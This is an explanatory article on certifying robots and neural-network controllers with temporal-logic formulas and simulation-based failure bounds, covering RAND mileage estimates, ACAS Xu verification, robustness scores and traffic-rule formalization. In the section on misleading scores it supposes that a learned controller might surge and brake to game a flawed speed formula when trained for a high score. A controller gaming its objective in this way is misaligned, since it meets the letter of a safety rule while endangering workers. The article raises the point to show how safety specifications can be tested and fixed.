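# Certifying robots and learned controllers against temporal-logic safety rules using simulation evidence

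## What is certified and what simulation can add

A safety certificate is a formal statement by a responsible body that a particular machine meets a stated safety requirement under stated conditions of use. For a press or a lift, the evidence consists mostly of drawings, calculations and a modest number of physical tests, since engineers know how the mechanism works and where it is likely to fail. Robots and vehicles increasingly run on learned controllers, which are software that chooses a machine's actions based on training data rather than rules written by a programmer. Nobody can tell what such software will do by reading it. One way to get evidence is to write the safety rule in a temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at each moment of a run. Engineers then simulate the controller many thousands of times, score each run against the formula, and use the scores to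 calculate a statistical bound on how often the machine will break the rule.

Most learned controllers are neural networks. As Katz, Barrett and colleagues explain in *Reluplex* (2017), a network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies each value from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. A very common choice, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match a set of examples or earn a high reward. The finished controller is a list of thousands or millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to an instruction like "slow down near people", so a safety engineer who would normally inspect the code has little to inspect. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues write in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*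 (2026) that such controllers are known to be hard to interpret, to do badly in conditions unlike their training data, and to go wrong in some cases when an adversary makes small changes to their inputs.

### Who claims what

The manufacturer builds the machine, states its operating domain (the conditions in which it may work) and assembles the evidence, often as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the machine is acceptably safe for a stated use. A testing body, typically an independent laboratory or inspection company, repeats some of the tests, witnesses others and reports the results. The approval authority, a public body, grants, refuses or withdraws permission to sell or operate the machine. Under some product laws, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity itself, and the authority checks afterwards, if at all. Outsiders must be able to check the evidence because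 the manufacturer knows the most about the machine and also has the strongest interest in its approval.

For example, a warehouse robot with a learned navigation controller might carry goods on 60-second missions, 60 times an hour. Its safety rule requires it to stay more than 0.5 m from people and, whenever a person is within 2 m, to slow below 0.3 m/s within half a second. The manufacturer would like to claim that the robot hardly ever breaks this rule. The natural way to quantify that claim is the failure probability, the chance that a mission drawn at random from a stated mix of situations breaks the rule.

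At 60 missions an hour, a failure probability of one in a thousand per mission means a breach about every 17 hours. One in a million means a breach about every 16,700 hours, which is nearly two years of continuous operation for one robot but only a week for a fleet of a hundred. Because the rule includes a safety margin, a breach does not necessarily cause an injury. The number of breaches that is tolerable therefore depends on how often a breach leads to harm, which may never become clear from the missions themselves.

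### Testing the real machine

The obvious way to gather evidence is to run the real machine for a long time and count what goes wrong. In *Driving to safety*, a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how long that would take for self-driving cars.

Their simplest case assumes a test without a single failure. Let *F* be the chance of a failure in any one mile and *R* = 1 − *F* the chance of getting through that mile safely. A car then completes *n* miles without failure with probability *R*ⁿ. If a car that is only just as bad as the benchmark would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate lies below the benchmark. In general the confidence is *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ, so the distance needed is

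*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. For that rate and 95% confidence, the formula gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

That is the version of the claim that requires the least driving. On the same model, a single death during the test would raise the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. Rates of more common harms are far easier to bound. For reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one would be enough, which is about two months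 of driving.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles. In September 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, published an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas, through June. This total is close to the 275 million miles in the RAND benchmark, but it doesn't show that the benchmark has nearly been met, because the formula requires miles without a death and Waymo's announcement gives no count of deaths. The benchmark also averages over all American roads, whereas Waymo's fleet, as Quartz (2026) notes, drives only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Waymo does report 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than among human drivers, which is substantial evidence about a more frequent kind of harm.

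The RAND argument is out of date on how quickly a fleet can accumulate miles. Quartz put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet seems to add about 50 million miles a quarter and could cover the RAND distance in under a year and a half. It can do this because it is already in service. An authority that must decide before release does not have those miles, and a maker of warehouse robots may never have such a fleet. Updates also make the evidence harder to use. Waymo is now on the sixth generation of its driving system, and miles driven by an earlier generation count towards a later one only if someone can argue that the two behave alike.

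By the same formula, the warehouse robot would need to complete about 3 million missions without a failure to support a failure probability below one in a million at 95% confidence. One robot would take 5.7 years to do this, with real people walking in front of it. A thousand simulators running in real time would finish the same number of missions between them in 50 hours and put nobody at risk, and the manufacturer could repeat the test after every update. Kalra and Paddock name simulation among the methods that should supplement road testing.

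### Proving that nothing can go wrong

The other usual route avoids counting by trying to prove mathematically that no permitted situation leads to a breach. If the proof succeeds, the length of the test no longer matters. The best-studied attempt concerns ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of the ACAS X family of collision-warning systems. Its designers had computed the best advisory for every encounter in advance and stored the answers in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To fit the table into aircraft hardware, researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes in the distance and angle to the other aircraft, its relative heading and both speeds, and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

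Katz and colleagues set out to prove properties of these networks for every input in a given range. Each network has 300 ReLU nodes. Once the sign of every node's input is known, the network reduces to linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 nodes allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of signs. Their program, Reluplex, starts without fixing any signs and splits into cases only when it has to. Fixing the signs for about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. They proved for 42 networks that an intruder directly ahead never produces a "clear of conflict" advisory. They proved another property for 41 networks, but the program ran out of time on the other four. A third search found an error, an input on which one network contradicted the table.

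These results establish which advisory the networks give for each input, but not how the aircraft then moves. Whether a turn prevents a collision depends on how the aircraft responds and on the advisories that follow each second until the two aircraft have passed each other. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the networks together with the aircraft's motion. They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid, started from every situation in which the aircraft are dangerously close, and worked backwards second by second to see whether any path began outside the system's range. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favor the system. The search found failures within a minute, and the original networks also failed when Bak and Tran replayed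 those cases. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path and the system turned it back.

They did prove safety, but only for the rounded version of the system and only for own speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, out of a permitted range of 100 to 1,200. Other proofs have different limits. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proves safety in the full loop for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, two simplified open-source systems that stand in for the real ones, which were not public. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) gives proofs with no time limit, including for ACAS X, but these require an existing hand-made safety proof about a model of the situation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) pursues a more modest design, in which the software first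 checks whether the current input falls within a stored extract of the original table and uses the network only if it does not.

Verification tools have improved a great deal since Reluplex. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe the field's 2026 annual competition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It included a network with 138 million parameters, compared with 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, and the runner-up was a program that its developers had an AI coding assistant write in two months. But a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The 138-million-parameter network classifies images and doesn't control anything, and the competition's vision transformers, a more modern design, had only about 70,000 parameters because their proposers shrank them to make verification feasible. Ladner and colleagues still call neural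 network verification an open problem.

Much less can be certified when the analysis includes the machine's motion. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) tests a new method on 12 standard problems with at most 12 state variables and 50 time steps. The method certified six of the eight problems in which the safety property holds. No tool in the comparison could handle the other two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. By comparison, a one-minute warehouse mission with ten control decisions a second has 600 steps, and the controller's input may be a camera image.

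For the warehouse, the need to model people is a more fundamental obstacle to a proof than computing power. If the model lets a person walk anywhere, no controller can satisfy the rule, because a worker can always step up to a robot that is standing still. If the model forbids this, the proof covers only workers who behave as the model requires. The authority instead wants to know how often the robot breaks the rule given how people really move in warehouses.

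### Two things called verification

Engineers use the word "verification" for both proofs and statistical results. Formal verification in the strict sense, as Manganaris and colleagues describe it, either shows that every possible execution of a model satisfies the specification or produces a counterexample. A proof of this kind allows no exceptions, and it applies to the model. A statistical result has the form "with 95% confidence, fewer than one run in a million breaks the rule, when runs are drawn at random from this distribution". It allows for failures and does not identify where they occur, but testers can obtain it for a controller of any size because they only have to run the controller.

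Bak and Tran show that a system can have a very low failure probability and still be unsafe. Alongside their backward search, they simulated 1.5 million random encounters and repeated this a hundred times. Encounters where the aircraft started at different heights produced on average only 0.07 failures per batch. A tester with a single batch would most likely have seen none and could have correctly reported a failure probability below two in a million at 95% confidence, even though the system is unsafe. The random runs of this type never produced a failure with the aircraft's own speed above 343 feet per second, while the backward search found one at 964.

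Titles do not always show what kind of result a paper contains. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (Akella, Rosolia and colleagues, 2020) ends with a lower bound on the probability that a real Segway satisfies its rule. This result is useful, but an authority would be badly misled if it took "formal verification" to mean that the Segway cannot fail.

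### From the rule to the decision

A certificate based on simulation depends on a chain of inferences, and each step needs an assumption that the previous step does not supply. The safety rule is first written as a formula in signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measured quantities over time. The formula is used to score a sample of simulated runs, and the scores give a bound on the failure probability in the simulator. Someone then infers a bound for the physical machine, and the authority bases its decision on that second bound.

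| Step | What it assumes | How it could fail in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Rule to formula | The formula expresses what the authors of the rule meant | A worker walks up to a stopped robot, and the formula counts a breach although nobody is in danger |
| Formula to scored runs | The runs use the controller that will ship, and the recorded distances and speeds are right | The engineers test last month's network |
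| Scored runs to a bound in the simulator | Chance picks each scenario independently, and nobody drops inconvenient runs | The engineers repeat the batch until it comes out clean |
| Bound in the simulator to a bound in the world | The simulated scenarios occur as often as in real operation, and the simulator gap (the difference between simulated and physical behaviour in the same scenario) is small or known | The night shift is busier than the simulated one, or dust on the floor lengthens the braking distance |
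| Bound in the world to a decision | The bound is low enough for the harm at stake, and conditions stay the same after approval | The operator moves the shelves, or the manufacturer updates the network |

The "95% confidence" in the final claim applies only to the third row. It accounts for chance variation in sampling, but not for a wrong formula, an unrealistic mix of scenarios or a simulator with too much tyre grip. Running another million simulations would not correct any of these errors.

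Akella and colleagues explain more explicitly than most how a result in simulation carries over to the real machine. They call a simulator accurate to within ε if, in any given environment, the simulated and real motion stay within ε of each other for the whole run with probability at least 1 − λ. Let *L* be the most the score can change when the motion changes by one unit. If the lowest score in the simulator, over all environments, is at least *L*ε, then the real machine obeys the rule with probability at least 1 − λ.

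The distance part of the warehouse rule illustrates the theorem. If the simulated robot never comes closer than 0.6 m to anyone, and the simulated distance to people is within 0.1 m of the real distance in at least 99.9% of runs, then the real robot stays at least 0.5 m from everyone in at least 99.9% of runs.

The 99.9% in the conclusion comes from the 99.9% assumed for the simulator's accuracy, which can only be established by comparing simulated runs with physical ones. At 95% confidence, this takes about 3,000 paired runs with no deviation larger than assumed, or 50 hours of robot time, which is feasible. Showing that larger deviations occur in at most one run in a million takes 3 million paired runs, which again means 5.7 years of robot time. Simulation can easily add scenarios, but in this form of the argument, the claim about the real robot can't be stronger than the physical evidence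 for the simulator's accuracy.

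## Turning a safety rule into a formula that scores each run

A safety rule usually starts as a sentence, and two engineers can read it differently. "Slow below 0.3 m/s within half a second" leaves open whether the robot must then stay slow, and whether the half-second starts when a person crosses the 2 m line or when the robot detects them. A formula in signal temporal logic has one meaning, so a computer can apply the same test to thousands of runs. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced the language. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits* (Maler and Ničković) later gave a typical example from circuit design: a signal's magnitude must always stay below 6, and whenever a trigger fires, the signal must drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

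### The language

A run consists of measured quantities that change over time. For the warehouse robot, let *d* be the distance in metres to the nearest person and *v* the robot's speed in metres per second. The smallest STL formula is a predicate, an inequality about the values at one instant, such as *d* > 0.5. Engineers combine predicates with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", where "φ implies ψ" means "not φ, or ψ".

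Three operators add time. G ("globally", or always) requires something to hold throughout an interval. F ("finally", or eventually) requires it to hold at some moment in the interval. U ("until") requires one thing to hold until another becomes true. Each operator has time bounds, counted from the current moment, so F[0,0.5] means "at some point in the next half-second". The warehouse rule becomes two formulas joined by "and":

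- the distance formula, G[0,60](*d* > 0.5)
- the speed formula, G[0,60](*d* < 2 implies F[0,0.5](*v* < 0.3))

The speed formula nests one operator inside another. Whenever someone is within 2 m during the minute, the robot must move slower than 0.3 m/s at some moment in the following half-second. A stricter rule than the warehouse one might need "until". For example, (*v* < 0.3) U[0,10] (*d* > 2) means that the robot stays slow until the person is more than 2 m away, which must happen within ten seconds. Formally, "until" is the basic operator. F[*a*,*b*] φ is short for "true until φ", and G[*a*,*b*] φ for "not F[*a*,*b*] not φ".

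### From a verdict to a score

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish a robot that passed a worker at 0.49 m from one that ran the worker over. Donzé and Maler (2010) point out in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* that this loses important information about physical systems, which are subject to noise and whose thresholds are often estimates. Fainekos and Pappas (2009) instead measure how far a run is from the opposite verdict in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Their robustness degree is the largest disturbance that can be applied at every moment of the run without changing the verdict.

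Computing this degree exactly would require comparing the run with every possible run that gets the other verdict. Both papers therefore use a recursion that starts from the predicates and builds up to the whole formula.

| Formula | True at time *t* if | Score at time *t* |
|---|---|---|
| *f* ≥ 0 | *f* is at least zero at *t* | the value of *f* at *t* |
| not φ | φ is false at *t* | minus the score of φ |
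| φ and ψ | both are true at *t* | the smaller of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | at least one is true at *t* | the larger of the two scores |
| G[*a*,*b*] φ | φ is true at every moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* | the smallest score of φ in that interval |
| F[*a*,*b*] φ | φ is true at some moment from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b* | the largest score of φ in that interval |
| φ U[*a*,*b*] ψ | ψ is true at some moment *s* from *t* + *a* to *t* + *b*, and φ is true from *t* until *s* | for each *s*, the smaller of ψ's score at *s* and φ's lowest score before *s*; then the largest of these values |

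A run's score is the formula's score at time 0. The predicate *d* > 0.5 scores *d* − 0.5 at each instant, and G takes the smallest of these values. If the robot's closest approach to anyone during a mission is 0.62 m, the distance formula scores 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12.

For the speed formula, suppose the lowest-scoring moment comes when a worker is 1.4 m away and the robot's lowest speed over the next half-second is 0.25 m/s. F takes the best speed margin in that half-second, which is 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.05. The implication means "*d* ≥ 2, or the robot slows", and its first part scores 1.4 − 2 = −0.6. The speed formula's score is the larger of −0.6 and 0.05, which is 0.05. The complete rule takes the smaller of 0.12 and 0.05, so the run scores 0.05.

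A positive score means that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative score means that the run violates it. If a run scores *r*, any other run gets the same verdict as long as the quantity in each predicate always differs by less than |*r*| from its value in the first run at the same moment. Donzé and Maler restate this guarantee from earlier work by Fainekos and Pappas.

The true margin may be larger than the score. In an example from Fainekos and Pappas, a quantity stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges allow anything between −2 and 2, so the true margin is 2, but the recursion scores the ranges separately and gives 1. For a run that satisfies its rule, this error is cautious. Fainekos and Pappas also prove that the score of such a run is exact if the formula contains only "and" and "always". This result covers the distance formula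 but not the speed formula, which contains an "eventually" and a hidden "or".

A score of exactly zero is ambiguous because it does not show whether the rule permits the boundary value. Donzé and Maler write their predicates with ≥ and treat zero as satisfied. But the warehouse rule requires more than 0.5 m, and a simulator that logs distances to the nearest centimetre will sometimes record exactly 0.50 m. Unless the testers decide beforehand to count such runs as breaches, the failure count will depend on which software they use.

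### Mixed units

The distance margin of 0.12 is in metres and the speed margin of 0.05 is in metres per second. The recursion compares them as plain numbers, although neither is physically larger than the other. If the engineers record speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin becomes 0.18, so the run scores 0.12 and distance looks like the weak point rather than speed.

The choice of unit can also reverse the order of two runs. Suppose a second run has margins of 0.08 m and 0.20 m/s. With speed in metres per second, it scores 0.08 and looks safer than the first run, which scores 0.05. With speed in kilometres per hour, the second run still scores 0.08, but the first scores 0.12 and looks safer.

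None of this changes the sign of a score, so a tester who only counts breaches can ignore it. It matters when someone uses the size of the score, for example to steer a search towards failures or to decide whether a run would still pass on the physical robot. Fainekos and Pappas define their margin with a single distance measure over the system's whole state, so the engineer must decide how many metres per second are equivalent to one metre before calculating any score.

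One sensible way to put distance and speed margins on a common scale is to divide each by the bound on the simulator's error in that quantity. If simulated distances are wrong by at most 0.1 m and simulated speeds by at most 0.02 m/s, the first run has a distance margin of 1.2 and a speed margin of 2.5. These errors would not change the verdict for any run that scores above 1. Reporting each rule's margins separately, with their units, is even simpler and loses no information.

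### Timing

The standard score measures how far values are from their thresholds and largely ignores how close events come to their deadlines. Suppose two runs both start with a worker 1.4 m away. One robot slows to 0.25 m/s within a tenth of a second and holds that speed. The other brakes at 2 m/s² and reaches 0.25 m/s exactly at the half-second deadline. Both score 0.05 on the speed formula, but the second robot drops below the 0.3 m/s limit only 25 milliseconds before the deadline, and slightly weaker braking would have broken the rule.

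Donzé and Maler also propose a second score, time robustness, which measures how far events can shift in time before the verdict changes. For a braking rule, a certifier would want both this score and the standard one. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2016) replace the standard score with one that uses averages and is quicker to optimize when a computer plans the robot's movements. Plain averaging over time would be dangerous for a safety claim, because 59 good seconds could outweigh one bad second.

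The recording must also be longer than the mission. *Confidence-Based Signal Temporal Logic and Application to Uncertain Cyber-Physical Systems* (Besset, Tillet and Alexandre dit Sandretto, 2026) gives a recursion for the necessary length. A predicate has length zero, "and" and "or" take the length of their longer part, and every temporal operator adds its upper bound. For the speed formula, this gives 0.5 + 60 = 60.5 seconds.

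If a worker comes within 2 m at 59.8 seconds, the robot has until 60.3 to slow down. Suppose the recording stops at 60 while the robot is still moving fast. Under Maler and Ničković's definition, an event must occur before the recording ends to count, so this run is a breach. A more lenient tool might drop the unfinished obligation and pass the run. If the robot typically takes 0.3 seconds to slow and encounters begin at random times, about one encounter in 200 begins too late for the recording to show whether the robot slowed in time. These encounters would far outnumber real failures if the failure probability were one in a million.

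A simulator can save time by stopping a run once the formula is settled. An "eventually" formula is settled once the event has happened, as Besset and colleagues note, and an "always" formula is settled at the first breach. However, the score might have fallen further if the run had continued.

Simulators also record snapshots, and the robot could come too close between two of them. Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which a score from snapshots still holds for the continuous motion. The score must exceed the most that the measured quantity can change between snapshots. If the warehouse simulator records ten times a second, no instant is more than 0.05 seconds from a snapshot. If the robot and worker approach each other at 2 m/s at most, the distance can fall at most 0.1 m below the nearest recorded value. A recorded minimum of 0.62 m therefore guarantees at least 0.52 m throughout.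 At five snapshots a second, the guarantee would be only 0.42 m, which is too little to show that the robot kept the required distance.

### Writing down the traffic code

The warehouse rule included specific numbers, but laws rarely do. The most sustained attempts to turn law into temporal logic concern German roads. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017), in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, point out that a vehicle's behaviour consists of positions, speeds and accelerations, whereas the law uses phrases such as "maintaining safe distance". They first wrote the rules with such phrases left abstract, then used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to define each phrase correctly. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, wrote rules for dual carriageways and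 tested them on a public dataset.

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, set out nine rules for German motorways. They collected the relevant statutes and court decisions, restated each rule in precise prose that lawyers could check, defined the measurable quantities and only then wrote the formula. The safe-distance rule shows how much this adds. A car must keep enough distance to stop if the car ahead brakes suddenly, but if another car has just cut in, the driver has three seconds to restore the gap. The required gap is

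*v*²/(2*b*) − *u*²/(2*c*) + *vT*,

where *v* and *u* are the speeds of the following and leading cars, *b* and *c* are their strongest braking, and *T* is the reaction time of the follower.

More than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each observed for several seconds, were checked against eight of the nine rules. About 37% failed to keep the safe distance, 22% broke the speed rule, 5% braked unnecessarily and 0.8% overtook illegally on the right. Only 36.56% obeyed all eight rules.

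These figures depend on values the engineers chose. They set the reaction time to 0.3 seconds, which suits a computer better than a person, and assumed braking of 10 m/s² for the follower and 10.5 m/s² for the leader. For two cars at 130 km/h, these values require a gap of only about 14 m. A reaction time of one second would require 39 m, and even more drivers would have failed. The evaluation also used yes-or-no verdicts, so a truck at 81 km/h, where the limit for trucks is 80 km/h, fails the speed rule just as a car at twice its limit would.

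*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) added five rules for intersections. It left out pedestrians, cyclists, buses, rail vehicles and signals from police officers, and assumed that the driver has a clear view of the junction. The paper summarizes the legal text for the stop sign as requiring drivers to stop and give way, while its formula requires three seconds at a standstill within 1 m of the line. At two real intersections, about 90% of vehicles satisfied the stop-sign rule, and most of the others rolled through slowly or stopped on or just past the line.

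### Rules that start from physics

Other rule sets start from a definition of safe motion instead of a statute. Responsibility-sensitive safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017, is the best known for cars, and at least three teams have since written it in a formal language. Maierhofer and colleagues object that it has no legal basis because it does not derive from national law. A vehicle could satisfy it and still commit traffic offences, so an authority that accepts compliance with it as evidence must separately check that the vehicle obeys the law.

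Robots that work beside people often follow a speed-and-separation limit, under which the required distance grows with the robot's speed. The reasoning is the same as for cars. While the robot reacts and brakes, it keeps moving, and so does the person. Suppose that people walk at up to 1.6 m/s, that the warehouse robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 m/s², and that distance measurements can be wrong by 0.1 m. The robot needs 0.1 + *v*/2 seconds to stop, so the required separation in metres is

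1.6(0.1 + *v*/2) + 0.1*v* + *v*²/4 + 0.1.

The first term is the distance the person walks, the next two are the robot's reaction and braking distances, and the last is the measurement error. At 1.2 m/s the robot must keep 1.70 m away. At 0.3 m/s it needs 0.55 m, which is close to the 0.5 m in the warehouse rule. A formula that requires *d* to stay above the required distance whenever the robot is moving has only one margin, in metres, because the physics of braking converts speed into distance. However, the result now depends on the assumed walking speed and brakes, and it does not cover a worker who runs.

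### When rules conflict

If a worker walks towards the robot at 1 m/s in a narrow aisle, the robot can back away at the same speed and break the speed formula, or slow down and eventually break the distance formula. Every possible controller therefore gets a negative score. A high failure count in such scenarios is caused by the rule, so more training would not reduce it.

Combining the two formulas with "and" also produces a score that doesn't reflect which breach is more serious. Suppose one robot slowly passes within 0.48 m of a worker, for a distance margin of −0.02, while another stays 1.5 m away but slows only to 0.35 m/s, for a speed margin of −0.05. The second robot gets the worse combined score, although most people would consider it less dangerous.

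Rulebooks, which Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, rank rules by importance so that a vehicle can break a minor rule when that is the only way to keep a major one. In the warehouse, the manufacturer could rank distance above speed and compare speed margins only between runs that score equally on distance. For certification, this suggests estimating a separate failure probability for each rule. An authority might tolerate a speed breach in one mission in ten thousand and a distance breach in one in a million, and a single combined probability would not show whether the robot meets either limit.

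### How a correct score can mislead

The speed formula is wrong because it requires the robot to be slow at some moment in each half-second, but not to stay slow. A robot that speeds up to 0.79 m/s and slows to 0.29 m/s twice a second satisfies it while averaging 0.54 m/s next to a worker. This takes only 2 m/s² of acceleration and braking. A learned controller might behave this way if its training rewarded a high score.

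One repair is

G[0,60](G[0,0.5](*d* < 2) implies F[0.5,0.5](*v* < 0.3)).

The robot must be slow at the end of any half-second in which someone has stayed within 2 m. This stops the surging, but a worker who steps beyond 2 m for an instant restarts the half-second count. The distance formula also needs a repair, because a robot standing still violates it when a worker walks up to it. The engineers could replace *d* > 0.5 with "*d* > 0.5 or *v* < 0.01". A parked robot with a worker leaning on it then passes, but its score can never exceed 0.01, so a search for low scores will keep finding this harmless situation.

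Published formulas can also contain simpler errors. In the printed motorway rules, the definition of unnecessary braking connects "the car is decelerating" to the other conditions with "implies" instead of "and". An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so every car that is not decelerating would count as braking unnecessarily. The evaluation software almost certainly did not use this version, because about 95% of vehicles passed, but anyone who copied the formula as printed would get a different result.

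The same property of "implies" lets runs pass without testing anything, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If nobody comes near the warehouse robot, the speed formula is true however fast the robot drives. A run in which the nearest person is 30 m away scores at least 28, so a batch of runs through mostly empty aisles has few failures and a high average score. The motorway study reported 100% compliance with its emergency-lane rule, which applies only in congested or slow-moving traffic, but Maierhofer and colleagues say that this situation did not occur in the recordings.

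At the intersections, most vehicles never passed a stop sign. If 80% did not, then 90% compliance overall would mean that half of the drivers who did face a stop sign ignored the rule. A useful report therefore states how many runs triggered each rule and gives the failure rate among those runs as well as overall. A robot that never leaves its charging station also satisfies every formula so far, and adding a formula that requires it to deliver the goods would close that gap.

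A formula also cannot account for anything the simulator does not record. If *d* is measured from the robot's centre and the robot extends 0.3 m from that point, a recorded distance of 0.62 m leaves only 0.32 m of clearance. If the robot is carrying a long pipe, there may be no clearance at all. A better formula would not help unless the simulator also recorded the missing quantity.

The best way to catch a faulty formula is to test it on runs whose verdict people already agree on. Gressenbuch and Althoff note that critical situations are rare in recorded traffic, which makes it a poor source of such runs. For the intersection rules, Maierhofer and colleagues built scenarios by hand for every rule, including one where a car fails to give way and one where a car drives through a red light. For the warehouse, the test set should include the surging robot, the parked robot and the empty aisle.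 Formulas drafted by a language model need the same tests. The faulty speed formula is a word-for-word translation of the English rule, so neither a syntax check nor a quick reading would catch the error.

### What resists formalization in the UK's draft principles

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must take account of a statement of safety principles when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The government published a draft in June 2026 in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which was open for comments until 9 September, according to its press release, *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026). The draft requires vehicles to be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. An earlier call for evidence had produced no clear definition of that phrase. People in public workshops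 often found it somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe how such a driver behaves, so the government wrote ten principles about behaviour.

| Draft principle | What a formula could check | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow traffic law and the Highway Code | Speed limits, red lights, stop lines | Exceptions and rules that conflict |
| 2. Keep control of the vehicle | Limits on acceleration, skidding and lane position | How smooth is smooth enough |
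| 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards | Braking within a set time after a hazard appears | What counts as a hazard, and whether the response suits the context |
| 4. Adapt to road and weather | A speed limit that falls with grip and visibility | How large the margin should be |
| 5. Behave predictably | Signalling before a turn | What other road users expect |
| 6. Improve road safety for all | Nothing within a single run | Risk to each group of road users, compared with human driving |
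| 7. Interact safely with all road users, especially those most at risk | Passing distance and speed near cyclists | Whether the driving is considerate |
| 8. Interact safely with emergency services | Stopping within a set time after an instruction | Whether a gesture was an instruction |
| 9. Operate only within design limits | Self-driving is off whenever the vehicle is outside those limits | Whether the stated limits are the right ones |
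| 10. Take account of the territory | Nothing within a single run | Whether the design and the comparison data suit British roads |

Much of the right-hand column would shrink if Parliament or a regulator made the rules more specific. If one of them stated how much room a car must leave a cyclist, for example, the formula would be quick to write. Principle 5 is harder because it depends on what drivers expect. A simulator could include a model of those expectations, but the score would then be only as good as that model.

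Principles 6 and 10 cannot be expressed in STL, because an STL formula is evaluated on one run at a time. Whether a fleet shifts risk from passengers to cyclists depends on accident rates across many journeys. Testers could still score each run with STL formulas and then compare failure rates between scenarios with and without cyclists.

Principle 10 also says that any comparison with human drivers should use British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. This could be awkward to apply, because only a little over a third of the vehicles in the German recordings satisfied the eight motorway formulas, and only for several seconds each. Either most ordinary drivers do not belong in the comparison group, or the formulas are stricter than the law as courts and police apply it. I think the second is at least part of the explanation, because a driver who briefly drifts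 slightly over the speed limit fails the formula but would rarely face a penalty.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a different approach for automated lane-keeping systems. The approach defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This gives testers a real group of people to compare the systems with, although it still relies on examiners to recognize good driving.

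The British government also considered but rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. It expects early deployments to be too small to yield statistically significant results, it lacks a reliable benchmark for each type of road, and collision figures are available only after the authorization decision. Before that decision, simulation can bound how often a vehicle breaks a formula, but the draft gives no number to compare the bound with.

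## Bounding the failure probability from sampled runs

With the safety rule written as a formula, engineers can find out how often a controller breaks it by running the controller many times and counting. Computer scientists call this statistical model checking. For the warehouse robot it has five steps:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the controller, the formula, the scenario distribution, the number of runs and the confidence level.
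2. Let a random number generator draw each scenario independently, including where everyone starts, how fast the workers walk and how slippery the floor is.
3. Simulate each mission and record it for at least the 60.5 seconds that the speed formula needs.
4. Score each recording against the formula and count a failure whenever the robot breaks the rule.
5. Calculate an upper bound on the failure probability from the number of runs and the number of failures.

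The calculation in the last step is the same for every machine, regardless of how many weights the network has or how many quantities vary between scenarios. Each run either passes or fails, so the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated flips of a biased coin.

### When every run is clean

The formula that Kalra and Paddock used for road miles also applies to simulated runs, solved for the failure rate instead of the distance. If *p* is the failure probability, *n* independent runs are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ, the acceptable risk of reporting a false bound, gives

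*p* = 1 − δ^(1/*n*).

Suppose no run in a batch violates the rule. The tester can then calculate the failure probability at which a batch of that size would have no violations with probability δ. A controller with a higher failure probability would produce such a batch less often, so the tester can report the calculated value as an upper bound with confidence 1 − δ.

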